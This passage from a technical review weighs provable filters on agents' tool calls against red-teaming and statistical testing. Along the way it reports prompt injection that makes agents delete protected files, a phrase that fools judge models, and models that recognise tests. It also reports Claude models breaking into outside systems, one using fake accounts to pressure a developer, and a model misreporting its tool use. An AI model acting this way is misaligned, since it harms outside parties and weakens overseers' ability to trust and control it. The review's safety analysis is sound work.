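| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered runs across the seven controllers was unsafe. Without the filter, up to 84.7% of a controller's runs were unsafe. At temperature 0, the 7B model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs, and the filter blocked the deletion each time. The 3B model completed more tasks with the filter than without it. It tended to change permissions too early, and when the software refused the change and prompted the model again, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model began every run at temperature 0 with the forbidden chmod and never finished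 the task.

### What the facts and lists have to contain

Baheri and Wei tested their first assumption by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state and call are known. They found no sign of this in any of the 160 rows they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation, four of seven rows failed. The test can expose a bad choice of facts, but passing it doesn't prove that the choice is good, because what happens next may depend on something earlier than the previous state or on a situation missing from the logs.

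An engineer can instead state how badly the assumption may fail. If transcripts with the same facts can lead to next-state probabilities that differ in total by at most η, this adds at most Tη/2 to the bound over T calls. With ten calls and η = 0.02, the bound rises by at most ten percentage points. But the engineer has to justify η, and can only estimate it from the cases in the logs.

Adding facts makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer observations for each row, meaning each combination of abstract state and call type. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 abstract states, and with 20 types of call there are 20,480 rows. A thousand observations of each would require about 20 million calls, unless many rows never arise or have only one possible result.

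The list of results must also be complete. Listing an impossible result only loosens the bound, but leaving out a possible one can make the bound false. For example, if "delete" can follow a link from an ordinary folder into the protected directory, and the engineer hasn't listed this, the filter may permit a call that destroys the production files. The same applies if a program can escape its sandbox and the engineer hasn't listed that.

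The facts recorded in the log must also be true. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of checking an agent's actions depends as much on what the log records as on how precisely one can write the rules. If text planted in a file could make the log show a confirmation that nobody gave, Baheri and Wei's filter would permit the change.

The largest model in the tests had 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The theorem doesn't depend on model size, so a stronger model can't exceed the bound while the assumptions hold. But it may be better at finding a result the engineer forgot to list, and tests with small models provide little evidence about that.

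### Rules that no filter can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any filter of this kind, however good its data. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks agents' use of packaged skills, starts from Fred Schneider's classic result that a monitor that watches a run and stops violations can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which any violation becomes certain at some point in the run, such as "never send a secret file".

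*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to agents whose actions can't be undone. The filter must decide before each action, never let a violation through, and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. It can enforce a safety property exactly when it has enough memory to recognise every acceptable beginning of a run.

The requirement "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. The filter has to permit or block a payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If it permits the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but it would be doing more than permitting or blocking actions.

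A filter needs memory to limit harm that builds up gradually. To limit what each recipient gets in a day, for example, it must keep a running total for every recipient, which four yes-or-no facts can't hold. Ray shows that a program can analyse rules with totals that only increase, although this may take a lot of computation. If the rules can use two counters that also decrease, no algorithm can decide in general whether the rules ever forbid anything.

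Ray also distinguishes facts that software can look up from facts that require judgment, such as whether an email contains personal information. Eight of eleven judging models missed 20 to 60 percentage points more violations when a 16-token phrase about an administrator's prior approval was added to the text they read. A certificate that relied on such a model for one of its facts would need a limit on these mistakes, including those an attacker can cause.

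Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray compared 389 tasks with and without a filter based on a 3B model, and found that 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and five only with it. Records of unfiltered runs therefore can't show how well a filter will work. Baheri and Wei's bound covers this effect because it holds for any controller, including a model that reacts to refusals. The bound doesn't predict how many tasks the model will complete.

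The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the guarantees of existing monitors cover only the next step or a short stretch of steps, and that no system reliably connects the safety of single actions to the safety of whole tasks. Checking a plan before the agent starts can help. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the plan as a small program with branches, and an automatic verifier, Dafny, tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules, including rules about steps that must come later.

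For example, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. The verifier rejects a plan that cancels without checking whether the passenger has flown, and the model has to repair it. During the task, a monitor checks each call against the same rules, and the plan specifies how to continue if the monitor blocks a call. In 207 tasks with each of four models, Soteria broke no rules, while the other methods followed the rules in at most 93% of runs. Its average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives.

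A language model also drafted Soteria's formal rules from the written policies, and people checked them clause by clause. If the formal rules omitted a requirement, breaking it would not count as a violation. The agent may also depart from its plan, so a proof that the plan includes a later step doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it.

### Commands whose effects nobody can list

Many agents can write and run programs, and "run this Python script" is a single call with almost unlimited results. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers a filter that must block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can recognise exactly those programs, because infinitely many programs compute the same function. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, since the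 agent can give the interpreter the dangerous program as data.

The theorem rules out a filter that blocks all the dangerous programs and no others. A filter that also blocks some harmless programs is still possible, so the paper's title overstates what it proves. Franco and Gershenson also prove that the problem becomes decidable if the agent's memory, the values it handles and its tools' running time are all limited, and an algorithm can recognise the dangerous calls. But in the worst case, any known method would take impractically long. Baheri and Wei avoid this calculation by never simulating the agent, but their method forbids some safe behaviour.

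*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty in another way. Its system runs each command on a disposable copy of the files, holds back the command's network requests and records its requests to the operating system. The real files change only if every recorded action is permitted. The system therefore has to check only what the command did in that run, without predicting what it would do on every input.

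Tether also attaches a label to each file and updates the label as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and blocks the second because the report's label has changed. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether counts this as a flow between them even if no data moved. This over-approximation catches every flow through the operations it tracks, but it causes false alarms. For example, a search through all files counts as reading the secret ones.

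Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove seven properties of their rules for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs concern Tether's simplified actions, and the researchers used randomly generated tests to check the software that derives those actions from real commands. In recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that consisted of actions it could model, and raised false alarms in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs.

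### Harm through permitted actions

Sistla and colleagues also found attacks that break no rule about files, networks or permissions, such as putting malicious code into a file the agent is supposed to edit. In about 28% of the runs they examined in one benchmark and 22% in the other, a person or another model had to understand the content. They conclude that no formal monitor could handle these runs.

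Steps that each look legitimate can also add up to harm. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 test cases of this kind, and the programming agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-Coder, carried out the harm in 73.6% of them. A filter with a counter can limit harm that is measured by a total, such as money sent or files deleted. When the harm depends on what the steps mean together, an engineer has to describe the harmful combination before a filter can limit it.

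*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a description can be. In one of its 600 tasks, a user asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Most of the general-purpose models tested completed harmful bookings like this one in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. The proprietary models did so in at most 3.6%, although some also left much of the harmless work undone.

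A filter that records only whether a booking exists would permit this one. Its certificate would still be correct, but only for a definition of harm that leaves out injury to the client. An engineer could make the filter also record how the temperature compares with the medical advice, but the SEAM tasks come from 150 different rules like this, and real work has many more.

Several agents can also do together what none of them could do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for goals that require a combination of capabilities, and its smallest example needs only three capabilities. For instance, if one agent can read customer records, another can send email, and the two share a folder, the records can leave the company even though neither agent could send them out alone. Separate certificates for the two agents would not cover this risk unless the facts in each certificate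 included what the other agent puts in the folder.

Persuasion is even harder to describe in terms of files or accounts. Franco and Gershenson compare a chatbot that leads a person to commit a crime with an agent that passes a dangerous program to an interpreter. The comparison is loose because people don't carry out whatever they read, but text alone does lead some of them to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI models led participants to sign real petitions and donate money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did and was also better at raising real donations.

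The effect can be much weaker in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a trial with 3,160 recruits, some of whom used a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. A filter could provably limit how many people an agent writes to and how often, but bounding what the readers then do would require a model of the readers.

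## What red-teaming shows, and how it compares with proved bounds

Red-teaming requires only the agent and a way to judge what it does, not a model of the agent or of the people it affects. It works on systems of any size and supplies most of the existing evidence about the safety of the largest models.

### One failure and many successes

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed real internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts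 to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An observed failure proves that Mythos 5 can do such things, even if nobody understands its internals. An over-approximation can't prove this, because it may include behaviours that the agent can't produce. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in that test is roughly 10% to 36%. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because customers set other tasks and the safeguards are on.

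A clean record proves less. After n independent trials without a failure, the hold-out formula used for reachable sets, with β set to 5%, gives a highest believable failure rate of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But at a rate of 0.1%, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses, the tester would need about three billion clean trials.

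The limit holds only for use that resembles the trials, and only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Failures are easy to overlook in a large set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed.

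Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A useful failure rate would count only runs with a working connection, because a model can break into an outside system only if it can reach one. There were far fewer of these runs than 481 million, so their failure rate is higher than the one in 120 million calculated from all transcripts.

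### Learning from answers that were harmless

A test that records only whether an answer was harmful loses information, because a prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These counts depend on a very reliable judge. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that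 wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for about 63% of the requests.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. With k sampled answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimated probability of harm is

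(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the copy. Suppose there is one harmful answer, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 5 under the copy. About 100 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing the harmful answer at all.

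On the benchmarks tested, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to give the same estimates. Making the copy requires access to the model's internals. The estimate is right on average, but it isn't a bound. If the copy tends to give different harmful answers from the original, most estimates will be too low, and a few will be far too high. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is not a reliable estimate for another, even a reworded version of it.

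### Extrapolating to more prompts

A widely used model will receive some prompts that are more likely to produce a harmful answer than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how high that likelihood will get. They calculate the probability that each test prompt produces a particular harmful answer, rank the prompts, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities.

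Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of harm of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) halves, from 8 to 4, when n grows tenfold. If that continues, the probability will be 10⁻² for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw no harm in a test of 1,000 prompts would therefore still forecast harm in about one in ten responses to the worst prompt in a release of 100,000.

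Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as the highest flood in a century, gives some reason to expect this pattern. The pattern holds for many distributions, but a tester can't be sure in advance that it holds for a particular model and behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a language model write the requests, and tested two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had trained them. When the method used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, it did so in 72% of cases. The errors averaged 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk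 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

The method fits its line to only the ten highest scores, so a different sample can shift the line considerably. It also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the answers they get. It would entirely miss a failure that depends on a secret trigger, because scores on prompts without the trigger can't be extrapolated to prompts that contain it.

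Both methods require access to probabilities or internal activity, which companies often don't disclose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a program that uses only prompts and responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough responses pass the chosen limit. If the program keeps a tenth of the prompts at each of three stages, and 40% of the final group's responses pass the limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000.

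Ordinary automated red-teaming also concentrates on prompts that cause failures, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it doesn't track how rare those prompts were to begin with. It can therefore find a failure without indicating how probable it is. RareTrap tracks that rarity, and needed as few as 200 runs per estimate.

The researchers tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked only for overlong answers and, on the open models, repetitive ones, both of which a program can measure without judging content. The random prompts are also artificial, because RareTrap makes each one by drawing random numbers and choosing the nearest tokens in another language model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often real users will encounter the problem.

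### Rehearsing a release

The best source of realistic prompts is what people have already sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses past conversations to test a new model. Researchers take conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then repeat the measurement after release to check the forecast.

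They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. When the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, cover only some of the categories. On those, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, little better than chance.

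Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

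Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without the differences in surroundings, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for chatbots, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but less so for agents, whose surroundings are much harder to copy.

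An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and databases, and testers can't run an unreleased model on the live versions. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge that saw a real and a simulated piece of work side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also use the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The test covered coding work by OpenAI employees, for which the researchers had a full record of the code.

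Few companies can fully reproduce the environment their agents work in. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Tools that would change the bank's systems return invented responses, so the tests show which calls the agent makes but not what those calls would do.

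Outsiders can run a cruder version of OpenAI's simulation. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Neither source helps much with very rare events, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

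### Why agents strain the statistics

The 3/n rule assumes random requests, but people who want an agent to misbehave choose theirs. If a request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone who sends it 500 times has a 39% chance of at least one success, and can then share it with others. The rule doesn't fit red-team results either, because red-team members also choose their prompts, basing each one on earlier answers. Their failure to break a system shows that it withstood a certain amount of effort by certain people. No formula converts this into a failure rate for ordinary users or a limit on what a more skilled group could do.

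Long tasks raise the question of what counts as one trial. Suppose a tester checks 3,000 single tool calls, finds no failures, and concludes that the failure rate is at most 0.1% per call. If every call were equally risky, a task of 200 calls could still fail up to 18% of the time. The real risk may be higher, because mistakes can build on one another and some situations arise only late in a task. Checking 3,000 calls from 15 long runs wouldn't solve the problem, because calls in the same run depend on each other. For failures that develop over a whole run, the tester has only 15 trials, and 15 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%.

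Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, but there is some evidence that models take being tested into account. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how people were monitoring or grading it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. A second model that read this reasoning judged such thoughts to have affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments. In simulated deployments, every measure of test recognition was within a factor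 of 2.6 of its value in real use.

If a model misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, more tests that it can recognise provide no new information about what it does elsewhere. Three million clean results then support the same conclusion as three thousand, which is that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is testing it. A proof that covers every input doesn't have this weakness, because it includes inputs that don't look like tests. The bound for a filter on tool calls doesn't have it either, and holds even for a model that is trying to deceive its testers.

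Even good red-teaming results can be hard to interpret. After the Mythos 5 incident, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the reason, which may be improved training or a better ability to tell when they are being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behaviour after release.

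### What the evidence supported at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is among the most detailed attempts to argue from such evidence that a company's models are safe enough. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It also argues that its monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

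The argument is structured like a proof, but its steps are judgments such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. The review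 was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

A safety argument based on a model's limited abilities resembles the proof that a vehicle with weak motors can't travel more than 25 metres in five seconds, because neither depends on the agent's goals. But engineers can measure a motor's strength and know that it won't increase. A model's limits are estimated from tests, in which it may have performed below its ability, and the estimates don't carry over to the next model.

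The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because a clean result is informative only to the extent that a dangerous model would have produced a different one. Suppose a test passes 99% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. Someone who initially thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 9% after a pass. METR (2026) had raised the same issue in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive the tests for misalignment were, given that the model might have recognised them.

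Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem goes beyond one company. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on existing benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on them. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but such checks have limited value if nobody knows what passing the tests means.

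### Proof and attack on the same classifier

For image classifiers, researchers can compare tests and proofs directly. They ask for what share of images the network's label is both right and robust within a tolerance ε. An attack program searches for changes that produce a wrong label, and a verifier tries to rule them out, so the true share lies between their results:

share proved ≤ true share ≤ share that survives attack.

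In the 2025 verification contest, α,β-CROWN's results on CIFAR-100 show that between 50% and 85.5% of the properties are true. A better verifier can raise the lower figure, and a better attack can reduce the upper one.

The gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy can be small if engineers train a network to make proofs easier. During training, they calculate bounds on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs and adjust the weights to tighten them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they trained a network to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 of the full range in each pixel value, it labelled about 46% of the unaltered images correctly and about 35% correctly under attack. They could prove that it would label about 33% correctly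 after any change within that limit. With a limit of 2/255, the figures were about 72%, 60% and 54%.

Training for tight bounds lowers ordinary accuracy because it excludes many functions that would fit the images better but that interval arithmetic can't bound tightly. A network that gets only 46% of photographs right is of little use, even if the proofs are tight. Later methods reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues reached about 53% ordinary accuracy and 35% proved accuracy at 8/255, and about 80% and 63% at 2/255, in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024).

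Networks trained only to withstand attacks do much better on both ordinary and attacked images than networks trained for proofs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that classified about 94% of the same photographs correctly, and about 74% under a standard set of strong attacks at 8/255. It was much larger than the networks trained for proofs and was trained on a great many artificial images, so provability doesn't explain the whole difference between its 94% ordinary accuracy and the 53% of the network trained for proofs. A new attack might reduce the 74%, whereas no attack within the tolerance can push the network trained for proofs below 35% on the test images.

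Attacks have overturned such figures before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, although the defences had withstood their inventors' own attacks. The standard attacks are now much stronger, which makes a repeat on that scale less likely. Developers of language models are in a weaker position because they have no comparable limit, covering every prompt, on how far their test results could fall.

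### The methods compared

Which method an engineer uses depends on the claim they need to support and what they know about the agent. The scales in the table come from the tests and examples described so far.

| Method | Claim it can support | Knowledge needed | Scale reached | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | This failure can happen | Access to inputs and outputs | The largest models and agents | Misses failures that nobody triggers or that appear only outside tests |
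| Random trials and simulated deployment | Failures are probably rarer than a given rate in similar use | Representative situations and a reliable judge | About 1.3 million conversations | Gives the wrong rate if the surroundings or users change |
| Forecasts of rare failures | The risk is probably near a given value | Usually output probabilities or internal activity | 100 times as many prompts as in the test | Wrong by more than a factor of ten in a minority of cases |
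| Qualitative simulation | Some courses of events never happen | Directions of change and the order of important values | Nine connected tanks | Predicts spurious behaviours or too many real ones |
| Verifying a network | Every input in a region gets an acceptable output | All the weights | 138 million parameters, for small changes to an image | Runs out of time |
| Reachability analysis | The system stays out of a region | The equations of the surroundings, and either the weights or limits on the actions | About 1,000 neurons and 12 state variables | The predicted set grows until it excludes nothing useful |
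| Proof from an explanation of a network | The network is right on at least a given share of inputs | All the weights and an account of the mechanism | Small transformers with simple tasks | Unexplained parts make the bound vacuous |
| BEAVER | The probability of a bad answer to one prompt lies between two limits | Next-token probabilities and a consistent judge | 70 billion parameters, with answers of up to 32 tokens | The limits stay too far apart to decide |
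| Certified filter on tool calls | The probability of harm in a task is below a limit, whichever model is in control | Every possible result of each call, and logs | 16 abstract states and six types of call | Blocks harmless calls, or gives a false bound if the list omits a result |

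## Whether the model covers the real system

A proof about an agent is a proof about a model of the agent, but people want to use it to draw a conclusion about the real system. As before, P is the set of predicted behaviours. B is now the set of behaviours the real system can show, including any the modeller failed to imagine. Let S be the set of behaviours that meet the specification, and H the set of harmful ones. The argument for relying on a bound has three premises.

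1. The model over-approximates the real system, so B ⊆ P.
2. The specification captures the harm, so S and H have no behaviour in common.
3. The computation is sound, so P ⊆ S whenever the program reports that every predicted behaviour meets the specification.

It follows that B ⊆ S, and therefore that no harmful behaviour occurs. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. For the corridor robot, the first premise is false if fresh wax lets it slide two cells at once. The second is false if the robot can also do harm by blocking the corridor during a fire. The third is false if the analyst forgot one of the possible steps.

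### What a model leaves out

Kuipers points out that every model rests on a closed-world assumption that "anything not explicitly included in the model is excluded". The Guaranteed Coverage Theorem applies to every equation that fits the model of the water tank, but none of those equations accounts for a tap that the modeller didn't know about.

Suppose the tank has a second tap that can add up to 3 litres a minute. If the engineer knows about the tap but not how far it is open, the inflow in the model becomes 4 to 11 litres a minute instead of 4 to 8. A full tank drains at 9.6 litres a minute or more, so the program can no longer rule out an overflow. The bound is looser but still true. If the engineer doesn't know about the tap, the program still proves that the tank can't overflow, but the real tank may overflow.

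An engineer can allow for some omissions without naming them by adding a disturbance of limited size to the model. The original proof had a margin of 1.6 litres a minute, so it still holds for any combination of leaks, rain and forgotten taps that adds less than that. But somebody has to justify the limit, usually by thinking of everything that might contribute.

A model can also include the conditions under which it stops being valid. Kuipers's model of two connected tanks has a rule for when the second tank bursts. QSIM then switches to another model, in which nothing holds the water back and the first tank drains completely. Compositional modelling is a related method in which a program assembles a model from a library of known mechanisms and decides when to treat the collection as complete. Other people can check the listed mechanisms, but the library contains only those that somebody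 has already described.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The main attempt to base the safety of advanced AI on such models is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The definition requires the world model to include all future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them.

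The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its internals. For example, an AI might propose a schedule for a power grid, and the operator would carry it out only if the verifier had proved it safe under every course of events the world model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Near the bottom is a learned neural simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are causal models that experts have fully audited, followed by models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. At the top are specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no model. People are especially hard to model both accurately and understandably, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting each person do anything within a stated set of behaviours and verifying the specification for every behaviour in that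 set. The analysis of the vehicle treated its unknown driver in the same way, and here too the resulting bound is looser.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who objects that proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the program would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its starting conditions, and that such data is rarely available.

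A model can be accurate without being exact. If a model puts a temperature below 50, it is right for every temperature below 50. The starting conditions don't have to be exact either, since a proof can begin from a set of states. The proof about the tank holds for any capacity between 80 and 100 litres, so nobody has to measure its capacity exactly.

This answers the complaint about approximation, but not the problem of the unknown tap. A dispute about biology shows the difference. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs are far beyond present science. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a narrower guarantee, that a virus can't infect people.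 One could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, and those rejections would be false alarms of the usual kind.

The narrower calculation is much more plausible than simulating the whole body, but it assumes that biologists know all the surface proteins and that a virus has no other way in. It also replaces "safe for humans" with "not infectious", so a sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

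Hatfield-Dodds's broader objection is that the approach only moves the problem, because someone with a world model, a specification and a proof still has to convince other people that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

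A proof can replace a hard question about behaviour with one that is easier to check. Whether the robot will ever fall down the stairs depends on its entire future, but the proof reduces this to whether the robot can go right from cell 3, which an engineer can investigate. However, the explicit assumptions include only those that somebody noticed. Red-teaming tests the real system, including anything the model leaves out, so it can expose omissions that a proof would miss.

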